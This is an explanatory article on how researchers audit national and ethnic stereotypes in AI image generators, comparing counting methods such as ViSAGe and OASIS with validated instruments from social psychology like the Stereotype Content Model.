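# Measuring National and Ethnic Stereotypes in AI Image Generators with Instruments from Social Psychology

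## Stereotypes, image generators and what it means to measure

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When the prompt names a nationality, the picture often shows a national stereotype. Researchers who audit these models usually show this by counting visible features such as clothing or skin tone. Social psychologists have older methods for measuring national and ethnic stereotypes, mostly questionnaires they tested before relying on them. An auditor could ask people similar questions about generated pictures.

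In 2023 Rest of World, a technology news outlet, ran the prompt "an Indian person" 100 times through Midjourney, a popular image generator. Ninety-nine of the pictures seemed to show a man, almost all the people looked over 60, and 92 wore a pagri (a type of turban) or something like it. Newer systems show the same pattern. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found traditional clothing in 28.4% of 2,060 pictures of people doing everyday things such as cooking and jogging, some of them made by Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

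Plenty of Indian men wear turbans, so counting 92 of them in the Indian pictures does not measure what is wrong with those pictures. An auditor could subtract the real share of Indians who wear turbans, which would measure how accurately the pictures show headwear. Another option is to measure variety. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) does this for gender, race and skin tone with Shannon entropy, a statistic that here runs from 0, when everyone falls into one category, to 1, when the categories are equally common. For 99 men and one other person, the entropy is about 0.08, which means very little variety. However, 99 women and one other person would also give 0.08, and entropy does not measure whether the men look wise, poor or ridiculous.

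### What happens between the prompt and the picture

In many commercial systems, a language model expands, translates or otherwise rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. This step is called prompt revision. OpenAI tells developers that its main language model does this automatically "for improved performance". The revision can add a lot of detail. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3, in Arabic, for a person doing sports in Egypt. The revised prompt described someone running along the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background.

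The image model starts to draw only after the language model has revised the prompt. A pyramid in the finished picture may therefore come from the language model, from the image model's own associations, or from both, and Urman and colleagues found that the revision itself adds stereotyped content. Some systems now add more steps between the request and the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt as part of making the image.

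Filters check both what goes into an image model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first refuses requests that break the company's policies, and a separate safety model that then checks the text and images going into the generator and the finished picture before the user sees it. Getty Images also uses a language model to filter prompts and an image filter to screen the results. OpenAI's published tests of its filters cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and similar categories, but they include no score for stereotyping, and a stereotyped image such as an old man in a turban breaks no rule.

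Safety filters can remove whole countries from an audit. Alsudais started with 209 countries and had to drop South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar after prompts naming them triggered safety flags or blocks.

An outsider can always see the original prompt and the finished picture, but only sometimes the revised prompt. OpenAI returns it to developers who use its programming interface (API), but Urman and colleagues note that the ordinary web interfaces do not show it and that users typically cannot turn revision off. They had also planned to include xAI's system, but dropped it when, around March 2026, it began returning an empty string in place of the revised prompt. When a filter blocks a request, the error may give the stage of the block and a broad label such as "violence", but not the classifier's scores, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. Commercial providers generally keep the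 image model itself closed, so an outsider can study it only by requesting pictures. Alternatively, an auditor can use an open model such as SDXL or Flux and run it without a revision step.

An audit of a commercial product therefore measures the whole chain as it was on the days the auditor sampled it. The chain also changes quickly. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October 2026, and its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* already covers the successor to version 2.5.

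### Three complaints about one picture

A stereotype is a generalised belief about what members of a social group are like. Only people hold beliefs, but a picture can match a stereotype or lead a viewer to form one. Stereotypes need not be hostile. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told Rest of World that even stereotypes that are not inherently negative reflect a value judgment and a "winnowing of diversity".

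People may object to generated pictures of a nationality for quite different reasons. One is that a group is missing. Rest of World found Muslims, who make up just over 14% of India's population, noticeably absent from its Indian pictures. Groups also go missing when the prompt is unmarked, meaning it names no nationality or ethnic group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) classified as white more than 96% of the people that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 drew from neutral prompts.

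Another complaint is that image generators include a group but always make it look the same. In the Midjourney pictures, 99 of 100 Mexicans wore a sombrero or a similar hat, and all 100 pictures of "an American person" contained a US flag, though few Americans would call the flag an insult. Urman and colleagues call this narrowing "flattening". They treat it as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping, since a narrow picture is stereotyped only when what remains is a recognisable set of clichés.

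A picture can also demean. Most of the Nigerian houses in the Midjourney set looked run-down, with peeling paint and broken materials. *Back to the Communities* (2025), which had eight groups of evaluators judge generated pictures, found a similar problem. The pictures of Kampala showed only rural places and poorer people, although it is Uganda's capital. The evaluators also saw stereotypes in the pictures of Switzerland, but described them as an idealised vision that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

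The Swiss case shows why one number can't measure all of these. A count of clichés would give Switzerland and Uganda similar scores, but people who looked at the pictures found the Swiss ones flattering and the Ugandan ones demeaning. Fixing one problem can also leave another in place. If Midjourney had drawn 50 Indian women and 50 Indian men, all elderly and all wearing prayer beads, women would no longer be missing, but the pictures would show nearly as narrow a range of people as before.

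### Nationality, ethnicity and perceived race

Nationality is membership of a state. Ethnicity is membership of a group whose members see themselves as sharing, for example, ancestry, language, religion or customs. National and ethnic groups rarely have the same members. Nigeria has more than 300 ethnic groups, and Doyin Atewologun, interviewed by Rest of World, described some visible differences between them, such as the black-and-white stripes in traditional Tiv dress, the red cap that has special meaning for the Igbo, and the way Yoruba women tie their hair. Midjourney's "Nigerian person" wore a generalised outfit that lacked this specificity.

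Perceived race is the racial category that a viewer or classifier assigns to someone based on their looks. For a living person, it may differ from how that person identifies. A generated person has no nationality, ancestry or racial identity, so an audit can use only the word in the prompt and the person's appearance in the image. In a table of results, "Indian" therefore describes the prompt, while "White" describes a viewer's or classifier's judgement of the image.

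Audits and company reports blur the distinction between nationality and race. OpenAI's 2025 addendum lists "Indian" as one of seven race categories, alongside white, Black and East Asian. It also gives "A stereotypical Indian person" as an example of a prompt whose results should show no demographic variation. But Indian nationals do not all look alike, and a classifier may well label someone from Nagaland, in the country's north-east, as East or Southeast Asian. A test that rewards uniformity would count that picture as an error. "Indian" can also mean Native American, and at least two of Midjourney's "Indian" people appeared to wear Native American-style feathered headdresses.

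### Reliability and validity

In psychology, a construct is something abstract that researchers want to measure, such as the ability to drive safely. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so licensing authorities use an instrument, a fixed set of tasks or questions with rules for scoring the answers. Their instrument is a road test with set manoeuvres, a marking sheet and a pass mark.

A road test is reliable if repeated measurements agree. Two examiners in the same car should give nearly the same marks, and a driver who does well on Monday should do about as well on Thursday. The test's validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting those marks as a measure of safe driving. A reliable test is not necessarily valid. If a test covered only parallel parking, its results could be the same every time, but dangerous drivers could still pass.

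That parking test fails on content validity because it leaves out most of what safe driving consists of. Structural validity concerns how the parts of the test combine into a score. If a perfect three-point turn can make up for running a red light, the score does not reflect safe driving, even if the individual tasks are good. Convergent validity is agreement with established measures of the same construct, such as the rating of an instructor who has spent 30 hours in the car with the learner. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts later outcomes, such as whether drivers with high marks have fewer crashes over the next few years.

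The turban count probably has excellent reliability, since two people counting turbans will rarely disagree by much. Its content validity as a measure of stereotyping is poor, because it ignores age, prayer beads and any resemblance to a sadhu, a type of spiritual guru. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor who has worked on diversity in Indian higher education, noticed that resemblance in many of the men. An auditor might add up turbans, beads and forehead marks instead, but this raises a structural problem, because the total assumes that each mark reflects one underlying belief equally. For convergent evidence, the auditor would need to check whether Indian viewers also find pictures with high totals more stereotyped. Predictive evidence would be harder to get, and might require showing the pictures to people who know little about India and checking what they then expect of Indians.

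### The level that evaluations skip

None of those checks can begin until the auditor has decided what stereotyping is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft Research and two American universities, build their account of AI evaluation around that decision. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

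| Level | What it contains | In the paper's example, text that demeans social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole loose range of meanings that people attach to a term | Every possible group and every possible sense of "demeaning" |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe | Chosen groups and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease |
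| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the patterns |
| Measurements | The numbers | The count for each output, or for a set of outputs |

Systematisation, the step from the first level to the second, is theoretical work. It includes naming the indicators (the variables to record) and stating how they combine. Operationalisation then turns the definition into a working procedure, which involves practical choices such as whether the annotators should be linguists, members of the groups concerned or cheaper crowdworkers. Application produces the measurements. A fourth process, interrogation, tests the results for validity, using the kinds of evidence above and a few others. Discriminant validity, for instance, requires that a measure of demeaning text not simply measure negative text in general.

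Separating the levels also helps distinguish disagreements about the concept from disagreements about the instrument. Someone who says that a turban is no insult to Indians is disputing the concept, while someone who says that the garment in picture 47 is a headscarf rather than a turban is disputing the instrument. Members of the group concerned can debate the concept without knowing anything about classifiers, which Wallach and colleagues count as one of the framework's main benefits.

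They argue that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both define stereotypes broadly without connecting the definition to anything observable, and both leave crowdworkers to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, which may conflict over, for example, whether a true generalisation counts. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, also applies the criticism to image studies, citing DALL-Eval and ViSAGe, but it does so in a single sentence, so for images the criticism is more asserted than demonstrated.

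The charge also fits some picture studies better than others. Alsudais sets out an explicit rule for what to label "traditional", which includes dress typical of a neighbouring country, and deliberately keeps the labels narrow. This is clear enough as a measure of clothing, but inferring a stereotype about a people from traditional clothing needs an argument.

Borrowing a questionnaire from psychology does not by itself supply that argument. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively transferring instruments designed for humans, such as competency tests, to AI systems. The problem is milder in an image audit than in a chatbot exam, because people can still answer the questions. But they would be describing a picture of one invented person, while the psychologists may have written the questions about a whole social group.

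To score pictures of "an Indian person" for stereotypes in a defensible way, an auditor has to state which beliefs about Indians a picture might convey, to whom, and how to combine the answers. Can the auditor work this out from the features that happen to stand out in the pictures, or does an existing psychological theory fit?

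## What existing prompt studies count

In most audits of nationality prompts, the auditor notices a feature in the pictures, such as a hat, a flag or a broken car, decides that it belongs to a stereotype, and counts it. Some newer audits start from a list of known stereotypes instead, or compare each count with how common the feature really is.

### From striking examples to counts

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion, an open image model, soon after its release. When they asked for a photo of an American man with his car, the car was shiny and new, but when they asked for an Ethiopian or Iraqi man with his car, it was in bad condition. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced a man who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war. Rewording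 the prompt did not help much. Asking for an African man and his "mansion" still produced a simple hut or a broken structure, and asking for a "wealthy African man" added a suit but left the same kind of house.

The paper shows two random pictures for each of these prompts but gives no percentages for them. It reports counts for occupations and household objects. For each of ten occupations, the researchers generated 100 faces and classified them with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared numerical space. CLIP classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of real software developers in the US are white.

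Bianchi and colleagues deliberately relied on examples. They argue that nobody yet understands these models well enough to skip careful description, and they cite research suggesting that a vivid picture often moves people to act more than a base rate does. Examples are a reasonable way to raise an alarm, but two pictures can't show how often a broken car appears, or whether the models portray Iraqis less favorably than Ethiopians.

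A year later, Rest of World audited Midjourney by counting what appeared in 3,000 pictures. It used five prompts (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) for each of six countries, with 100 pictures per combination. Of the 100 pictures of "an American person", 94 showed women, while those for the other five countries mostly showed men. For most countries, the men looked over 60 and the women between 18 and 40. For China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, the median skin tone for "a woman" was at least two levels lighter than for "a person" on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-level classification that dermatologists use. A US flag appeared in 84 of the 100 pictures of American food.

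According to *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the outlet's own note on the project, the journalists left people of unclear gender out of the totals and offered the full archive of pictures to anyone who wanted to check.

These numbers are hard to compare between countries because each measures how often a different feature appears. Midjourney drew US flags even more often than turbans or sombreros, but that doesn't mean it stereotyped Americans most severely.

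### One question for 206 countries

Alsudais avoided that problem by asking about clothes everywhere. For each of 206 nationalities, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each drew one picture of people doing each of five activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop.

Traditional clothes appeared in 70.4% of the pictures for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia, compared with 28.4% overall. They were also more common in pictures for poorer countries, appearing in 53.3% of those for countries that the World Bank classes as low-income and 41.6% for the lower-middle-income group. Traditional clothes were more strongly associated with region than with income, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.43 for region and 0.28 for income.

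Alsudais also recorded whether anyone jogging or playing soccer wore clothes impractical for the sport, including formal suits, and found this in 15.9% of 824 pictures. Gemini, the newer model, drew traditional clothes less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but impractical ones more often (18.2% against 13.6%).

Each country's figure is based on only ten pictures. As a check, Alsudais requested ten more pictures of one country's soccer players, and nine again showed clothes that were both traditional and impractical. But that country's first pictures had also received both labels, so the check can't show whether players first shown in ordinary clothes would be shown in them again on a second run.

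Alsudais then looked at alignment scores, which researchers use to judge how well a picture matches its prompt. All three scoring models gave higher average scores to the pictures with traditional clothes, although no prompt had asked for such clothes. With scores multiplied by 100, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 80.0 for these pictures and 74.4 for the rest. The averages were 26.6 and 24.7 for ALIGN, an older model, and 33.5 and 32.8 for CLIP. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt text and rescored the same pictures, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures with ordinary clothes, though the difference was slight for GPT-4.1 mini. CLIP still gave higher scores to the pictures with traditional clothes. A developer who picks the best of several pictures by alignment with a nationality prompt would therefore tend to keep the ones with traditional clothes.

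Prompt revision may be one source of the traditional clothes in DALL-E 3 pictures. OpenAI's revised prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures with traditional clothes and 16.6% of the others. Part of this gap could come from the mix of activities rather than from the word itself. The word appeared in 88% of the revised cooking prompts and only 1% of the laptop ones, and cooking pictures showed traditional clothes most often. In cooking prompts the word may also describe the food, as in one revision that asked for a Saudi couple in traditional attire preparing "a traditional Saudi dish".

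Urman and colleagues had stronger grounds for blaming prompt revision. They gave two open models with no revision step the original and OpenAI-revised versions of prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India. They then compared the images generated from each version, keeping all other settings the same.

They also count words without choosing one like "traditional" in advance. For each country, they find the ten words that revision adds unusually often compared with other countries, then calculate the share of 280 everyday prompts that receive at least one of them. If the same few words appear in prompts about housing, policing and transport alike, the revised prompts describe the country with a narrow vocabulary. A person still has to judge whether the most distinctive words are clichés.

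### Checking pictures against a list

An auditor can also start from stereotypes that people are known to hold. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) built a list of these, *SeeGULL*, covering 178 countries. They gave large language models known stereotypes, written as pairs such as a nationality and an adjective, and had the models produce more. For each of the most distinctive candidates, they asked three people living in the same region as the group whether the pair matched a commonly held opinion. The annotators did not have to agree with the opinion. At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the pairs as stereotypes, but all three recognised only 1,171, about 15% of those.

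Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, used this list to audit generated images. Annotators first reduced its 1,994 attributes to 385 that a picture can show, such as "sombrero". The researchers then had Stable Diffusion draw 15 pictures for each of 135 national groups, using prompts that asked, for example, for a photo of a Mexican person. Three annotators looked at each picture without seeing the nationality and ticked the attributes they saw. Half of the attributes they could choose from were stereotypes about that group, and the rest were picked at random from the other visual attributes in the list.

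The result is a ratio that the paper calls stereotypical tendency:

θ = L(stereotypes) / L(random)

L is the average share of times annotators ticked an attribute shown beside a picture of the group. For Indians, it was 0.15 for stereotypes and about 0.01 for random attributes, and the ratio of the unrounded values is 12.08. Across all the groups, annotators were on average three times as likely to tick a stereotype as a random attribute.

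The random attributes are a sensible control for annotators who see almost anything in a picture, but they also make the ratio unstable. Nigerians have a ratio of 27.3 and Mexicans 2.2, although annotators found stereotypes more than twice as often in the Mexican pictures (0.20 against 0.08). Togolese people and Thais, with stereotype rates of 0.35 and 0.01, have no usable ratio because annotators ticked almost no random attributes for either. The published results also have separate rows for "Nepali", at 5.94, and "Nepal", at 0.62, so the same people score well above chance in one row and below it in the other.

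A long attribute list can also hide an extreme stereotype, because L averages over the whole list. SeeGULL has 63 visual attributes for Australians and 46 for Mexicans, but only one for about 30 other groups, including the Swiss and Canadians. If every Mexican in the pictures wore a sombrero and showed none of the other 45 attributes, L would be 1/46, or about 0.02.

Missing entries cause the opposite problem. *SoS* (2026), an audit of prompts in different languages, found none of SeeGULL's Finnish stereotypes in one model's pictures from Finnish prompts, even though image models kept drawing snowy forests for those prompts.

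ViSAGe also ranks countries by how offensive their pictures are, with Jordan among the worst, although nobody rated the pictures themselves for offensiveness. Jha and colleagues combined SeeGULL's ratings of how offensive the words are with how often annotators ticked those words, which was only 2% of the time for Jordanians. A rating of the word "poor" may not apply to a particular picture of a poor person, which could be respectful or cruel.

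### Subtracting the real-world rate

Neither a list nor a raw count takes account of what people in a country actually look like. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, argue that a stereotype is an exaggeration, so a set of pictures is stereotyped only if it shows a feature more often than real life does. Their Stereotype Score is:

Ψ = max(0, P − P*)

P is the share of generated pictures with the feature, and P* is the share of the real group that has it. If P is lower than P*, the score is zero.

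Stable Diffusion 3, for example, put turbans on 69% of the Iranians it generated. OASIS gives the real share as 0.2%, so the score is 69 − 0.2 = 68.8 percentage points. Under a fairness test with a 50% target for every feature, half of the generated Iranians would have to wear turbans, which is absurd. For Indians, OASIS uses a real rate of 2%, so the Midjourney pictures with 92 turbans out of 100 would score about 90 points.

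To get P, the researchers generated 2,000 pictures per nationality from each of three open models and asked ChatGPT for likely stereotypes. For each feature, they then used CLIP to classify each picture as closer to a sentence describing the feature's presence or one describing its absence. But one pair of sentences for Tunisians contrasts a person in a chechia, a traditional hat, with a person "not wearing any headwear", so neither sentence fits a man in a baseball cap.

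The paper also gives a formula for P that multiplies the results for all the pictures. With yes-or-no results, it gives zero divided by zero whenever two pictures have different results, so the published percentages only make sense as simple proportions.

A model could get a perfect Stereotype Score for gender by drawing the same man and the same woman over and over. OASIS therefore has a second measure, the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS), for how much the pictures vary along a feature. CLIP turns each picture into a long list of numbers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which those numbers vary (u₁, u₂ and so on) and the strength of each (σ₁, σ₂ and so on). Subtracting CLIP's numbers for "a person without a beard" from those for "a person with a beard" gives the direction of the feature, δ. The score is then:

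WALS = (σ₁ δ·u₁ + σ₂ δ·u₂ + …) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Here δ·u measures how closely the two directions line up. Suppose there are only two directions, with strengths 3 and 1, and beards line up 0.1 with the strong one and 0.5 with the weak one. WALS is then (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. If the alignments are swapped, it is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.4, because beards now account for more of the variation between the pictures. Anyone who reuses the formula also has to decide how to handle the signs, since the technique can return each direction pointing either way and opposite signs would cancel out. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to produce little variety for all three nationalities, even on features where it had reduced the stereotype.

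The real rate, P*, is harder to find. Censuses record how many people are men or women, but not how many wear sombreros. Where statistics were hard to get, the researchers treated the feature as a personal choice and set P* at 50%. Their results therefore assume that half of all Mexicans wear a sombrero. The last column below uses 1% instead, which is also a guess but a more believable one.

| Model | Mexicans with a sombrero in the pictures | Score if the real rate is 50% (published) | Score if the real rate is 1% |
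|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 56.6% | 6.6 | 55.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.6% | 0 | 16.6 |
| FLUX.1 | 58.6% | 8.6 | 57.6 |

None of the models overrepresents sombreros much if the published rate is used, but two do so severely if the lower rate is used. The paper also reports that stereotype scores fall as a country's number of internet users rises, but this is weak evidence because it rests on three countries and several assumed rates.

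The choice of features can change an audit's conclusion just as much. Of the Indians FLUX.1 generated, only 0.1% wore turbans and 31.6% were men, so it scores zero on both features. An auditor who looked only for the old men in turbans reported in Midjourney's images would conclude that the problem was gone. But 86.7% of FLUX.1's Indians wore a tilak or bindi, a mark on the forehead, which scores 36.7 even if half of all Indians wear one. FLUX.1's images may show a cliché of Indian women instead of one of Indian men.

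### The base-rate problem

Better statistics would fix the sombrero score but would not settle which pictures are objectionable. How common a feature is in reality, whether it belongs to a stereotype, and whether it demeans anyone are separate questions, and most combinations of answers occur.

Most Sudanese people have dark skin, and SeeGULL lists "dark" as a stereotype about them. ViSAGe therefore counts an accurate picture as stereotyped, while OASIS would give it a score of about zero. OASIS seems right about skin colour, but its approach works less well for a feature that is both common and demeaning. Annotators saw "poor" in about half of ViSAGe's pictures of Bangladeshis. The Stereotype Score is 50 − 20 = 30 if an auditor uses a poverty line that puts 20% of Bangladeshis below it, but zero if the line puts 60% below it. A Bangladeshi insulted by the pictures would be equally insulted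 in both cases.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an image is harmful, either. A US flag on a dinner plate would score very high on OASIS because it is rare in real life and an obvious cliché. But like the idealised Swiss pictures in *Back to the Communities*, it would offend hardly anyone.

Conversely, a rare picture can do real damage. In July 2023 BuzzFeed published 195 Midjourney pictures of Barbie dolls from different countries. According to Rest of World, the doll for South Sudan carried a gun, and that one picture was enough to offend. In Rest of World's own set, one of the 100 pictures of New Delhi streets seemed to show a riot. A feature that appears once in 100 pictures barely affects any average, but a user who receives that picture sees only the riot.

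Real-world rates also depend on which population the auditor uses for comparison. Two per cent may be about right for turbans among all Indians, but the rate is much higher among Sikh men and much lower among Indian women. Bianchi and colleagues compared the software developers in their generated images with American ones because the model's training data came from a dataset built in the US. A smaller share of developers worldwide are presumably white, so a global comparison would have made the model's 99% look even more extreme.

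The right comparison also depends on what people are doing. Someone may wear traditional clothes at home and shorts to go jogging, so a national rate for traditional clothes is the wrong comparison for a picture of joggers. In some Gulf countries many men wear a long robe to a coffee shop, so part of Alsudais's 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa may be accurate. The "impractical" label avoids this problem, since nobody needs national statistics to see that a suit is bad for soccer.

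### What counting does well

Prompt studies take little enough work to cover most of the world. Alsudais needed only 2,060 pictures for 206 nationalities, and could add Gemini 3 Pro Preview later by running the same prompts again. Repeating a count on new models also shows which clichés last. In 2023, red paper lanterns appeared in almost all of Rest of World's images of Beijing streets. *Culture in Action* (2025), an audit of pictures of social activities, still listed red lanterns among the three most exaggerated features of both Chinese celebrations and Chinese meals. For Brazil, its lists included favela backgrounds and too many flags.

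Developers can also use counts to find what to fix. One revised prompt in Alsudais's study described soccer players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the clothing in the resulting picture was both traditional and impractical. A developer can delete that instruction and try again. A low score for how friendly the players look would be much less useful for deciding what to change.

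Some tests of generated pictures can be done without a real-world rate to compare against. In ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues asked for pictures of rich and poor people of the same nationality. The rich and poor Swiss looked quite different, but a rich Bangladeshi looked much like a poor one. This suggests that the word "rich" only partly affected the pictures of Bangladeshis, a fault an auditor can identify without knowing how many Bangladeshis are rich.

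With open models, an auditor can also examine unfinished pictures. Dehdashtian and colleagues used the first step of FLUX.1's generation of an Iranian person to estimate what the finished picture would look like. The estimate showed a turban and a beard, even in cases where the finished picture had neither. In those cases, people who rated only the finished picture would miss the stereotype.

Close inspection also reveals problems that a questionnaire about people's character would not cover. Siu Yan Ho, who researches Chinese food culture, told Rest of World that Midjourney often drew chopsticks in threes, and that an odd number is extremely inauspicious. Counting the meals shown with chopsticks would also have missed this.

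ViSAGe had to leave out character traits. When its annotators decided which attributes a picture can show, they kept "sombrero" but excluded words such as "kind", "professional" and "unintelligent" because they doubted that anyone could see them in an image. People do form such impressions from pictures, so an auditor who wants to know what those impressions are has to ask viewers.

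## Choosing a psychological instrument

Psychologists have been asking people what they believe about nationalities since at least the 1930s. Almost all of their questions ask about a named group, such as "Germans" or "Turks". An auditor who borrows these questions has to decide which beliefs to ask about, then check whether the questions still work for a generated image of an imaginary person.

### An adjective checklist

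In 1933 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and the names of ten national and ethnic groups. The students picked the adjectives that seemed typical of each group, then marked the five most typical ones. A group's stereotype was the list of adjectives with the percentage of students who had marked each. Katz and Braly also measured how much the students agreed about a group by counting the fewest adjectives needed to cover half of all the marks. This number would be 2.5 if every student marked the same five adjectives, and 42 if the marks were spread evenly across the list.

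Researchers repeated the study at Princeton roughly every 20 years. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) report in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that the stereotypes mostly became more favourable and the students agreed less about them. They call the checklist one of the few consistently documented measures of stereotypes across groups, but criticise it for having no theory behind it.

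An auditor could give the same list to people looking at generated pictures. ViSAGe's annotators did something similar with attributes such as "sombrero", but the checklist would also cover the character traits that ViSAGe left out. However, the results, like Rest of World's counts, would be hard to compare between countries. For example, 60% of viewers might call the generated Germans "scientifically-minded" and 60% might call the generated Italians "musical".

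A checklist also makes it easy for respondents to tick a word they would never have thought of on their own. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, describe this as measuring recognition rather than recall.

### Warmth and competence

Fiske and colleagues developed the Stereotype Content Model (SCM) to compare all groups on the same scales. In this model, stereotypes vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-intentioned, friendly and trustworthy people think a group is, and competence is how able they think it is to carry out its intentions. Fiske and colleagues reason that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well and is able to act on those intentions.

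The 2002 paper contains several versions of the questionnaire. This one has the best-tested items:

| Scale | Items | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "As viewed by society, how … are members of this group?" with competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent, skilful | .94 |
| Warmth | The same question with friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured, sincere | .90 |
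| Status | How prestigious the group's typical jobs are; how economically successful its members have been | .89 |
| Competition | Whether special breaks for the group make things harder for "people like me"; whether resources that go to the group take away from people like me | .67 |

Participants answer from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers average each participant's answers within a scale, then average across participants, giving each group one warmth score and one competence score. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items correlate, with a maximum of 1.

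Fiske and colleagues revised the items as they tested them. An earlier competence scale included "competitive" and "independent", and groups that scored high on it also tended to score high on competition (a correlation of .55 in one sample). They suspected that those two words contributed to the correlation, so they dropped them. With the new scales, the correlation was −.16, too small to distinguish from zero.

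The phrase "as viewed by society" also makes it easier for participants to report an ugly stereotype without seeming to endorse it. The instructions told them, "We are not interested in your personal beliefs", and asked how they thought others saw the group. To check that participants were reporting a shared view, the researchers compared the answers of white women, white men and members of minorities. Only 8% of 280 comparisons showed a difference.

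#### Four kinds of stereotype

In one sample, 148 students rated 25 groups, including some they belonged to. Many groups scored high on one dimension and lower on the other. Older theories treated prejudice as plain dislike, which does not fit a stereotype of elderly people as kind but incapable.

| Stereotype | Examples from the US study | Competence | Warmth | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
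| Competent and warm | Middle-class people, Christians, students | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration |
| Competent but less warm | Asians, Jews, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | Envy |
| Warm but less competent | Elderly people, disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | Pity |
| Neither | Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | Contempt |

Psychologists usually draw the combinations of warmth and competence as four quadrants, but the boundaries depend on how groups score relative to each other. The groups that attract envy average 3.23 for warmth, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so an auditor who drew the line at 3 would classify them as both warm and competent. A warmth score of 3.2 for pictures of one nationality is therefore hard to interpret without scores for other pictures.

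Nationalities appear in all four quadrants. In a representative sample of American adults, the Irish scored about 3.7 for competence and 3.8 for warmth, the British 3.9 and 3.2, and Turks 2.9 and 2.7 (*The Stereotype Content Model*, a W. W. Norton textbook section). Europeans place the Irish among the warm but less competent nations, alongside Italians and Greeks, so there is no single correct score for "Irish" against which to check a picture.

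#### Where the stereotypes come from

The SCM also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. In the student sample, status and competence correlated at .98 across groups, and competition and warmth at −.64.

A correlation of .98 between status and competence may mean that the two scales measure the same thing. Fiske and colleagues had anticipated this problem and removed a question about education from the status scale because it was close to "intelligent", but the correlation did not change. They also argue that the result was not inevitable, since people could have said that society sees the rich as lucky or dishonest rather than able. Averaging over many participants also contributes to such high correlations. Within one person's answers, the correlation between competition and warmth was only −.31 on average, and in an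 earlier sample it was −.11.

An experiment described by W. W. Norton gives better evidence about cause. Participants who read about an invented immigrant group judged it competent if its members had been economically successful at home, and warm if their home country was seen as cooperative.

The prediction that people seen as having higher status are also seen as more competent is useful for image audits, because generated pictures contain many status cues. If it also holds for pictures, viewers should see Stable Diffusion's Ethiopian man as less competent when he stands beside a broken car than beside a new one, even though the car's condition is no evidence of his ability. Counting the broken cars in generated pictures can't show whether viewers judge him this way.

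### From stereotypes to feelings and behaviour

Warmth and competence scores matter more because they are connected with how people treat each other. In *The BIAS Map* ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) extended the SCM to behaviour, using two surveys with 616 people in total and two experiments with 350. They found that perceived warmth mainly affects active behaviour, so people tend to help groups they see as warm and harass groups they see as cold. Perceived competence affects passive behaviour, so people associate with groups they see as competent and neglect those they see as incompetent.

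Mixed stereotypes lead to mixed treatment. People may help the elderly while leaving them out, or do business with an envied minority until a crisis makes it a target. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) argues that emotions link the stereotype to the behaviour, and cites earlier research in which feelings about a group often predicted discrimination better than beliefs did.

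An auditor can measure the emotions directly. In the 2002 paper, 55 students rated how far each group made their own group feel 24 emotions, again "as viewed by society". Four scales came out of the answers:

- admiration (admiring, fond, inspired, proud, respectful)
- envy (envious, jealous)
- pity (pitying, sympathetic)
- contempt (eight items, including disgusted, hateful and resentful)

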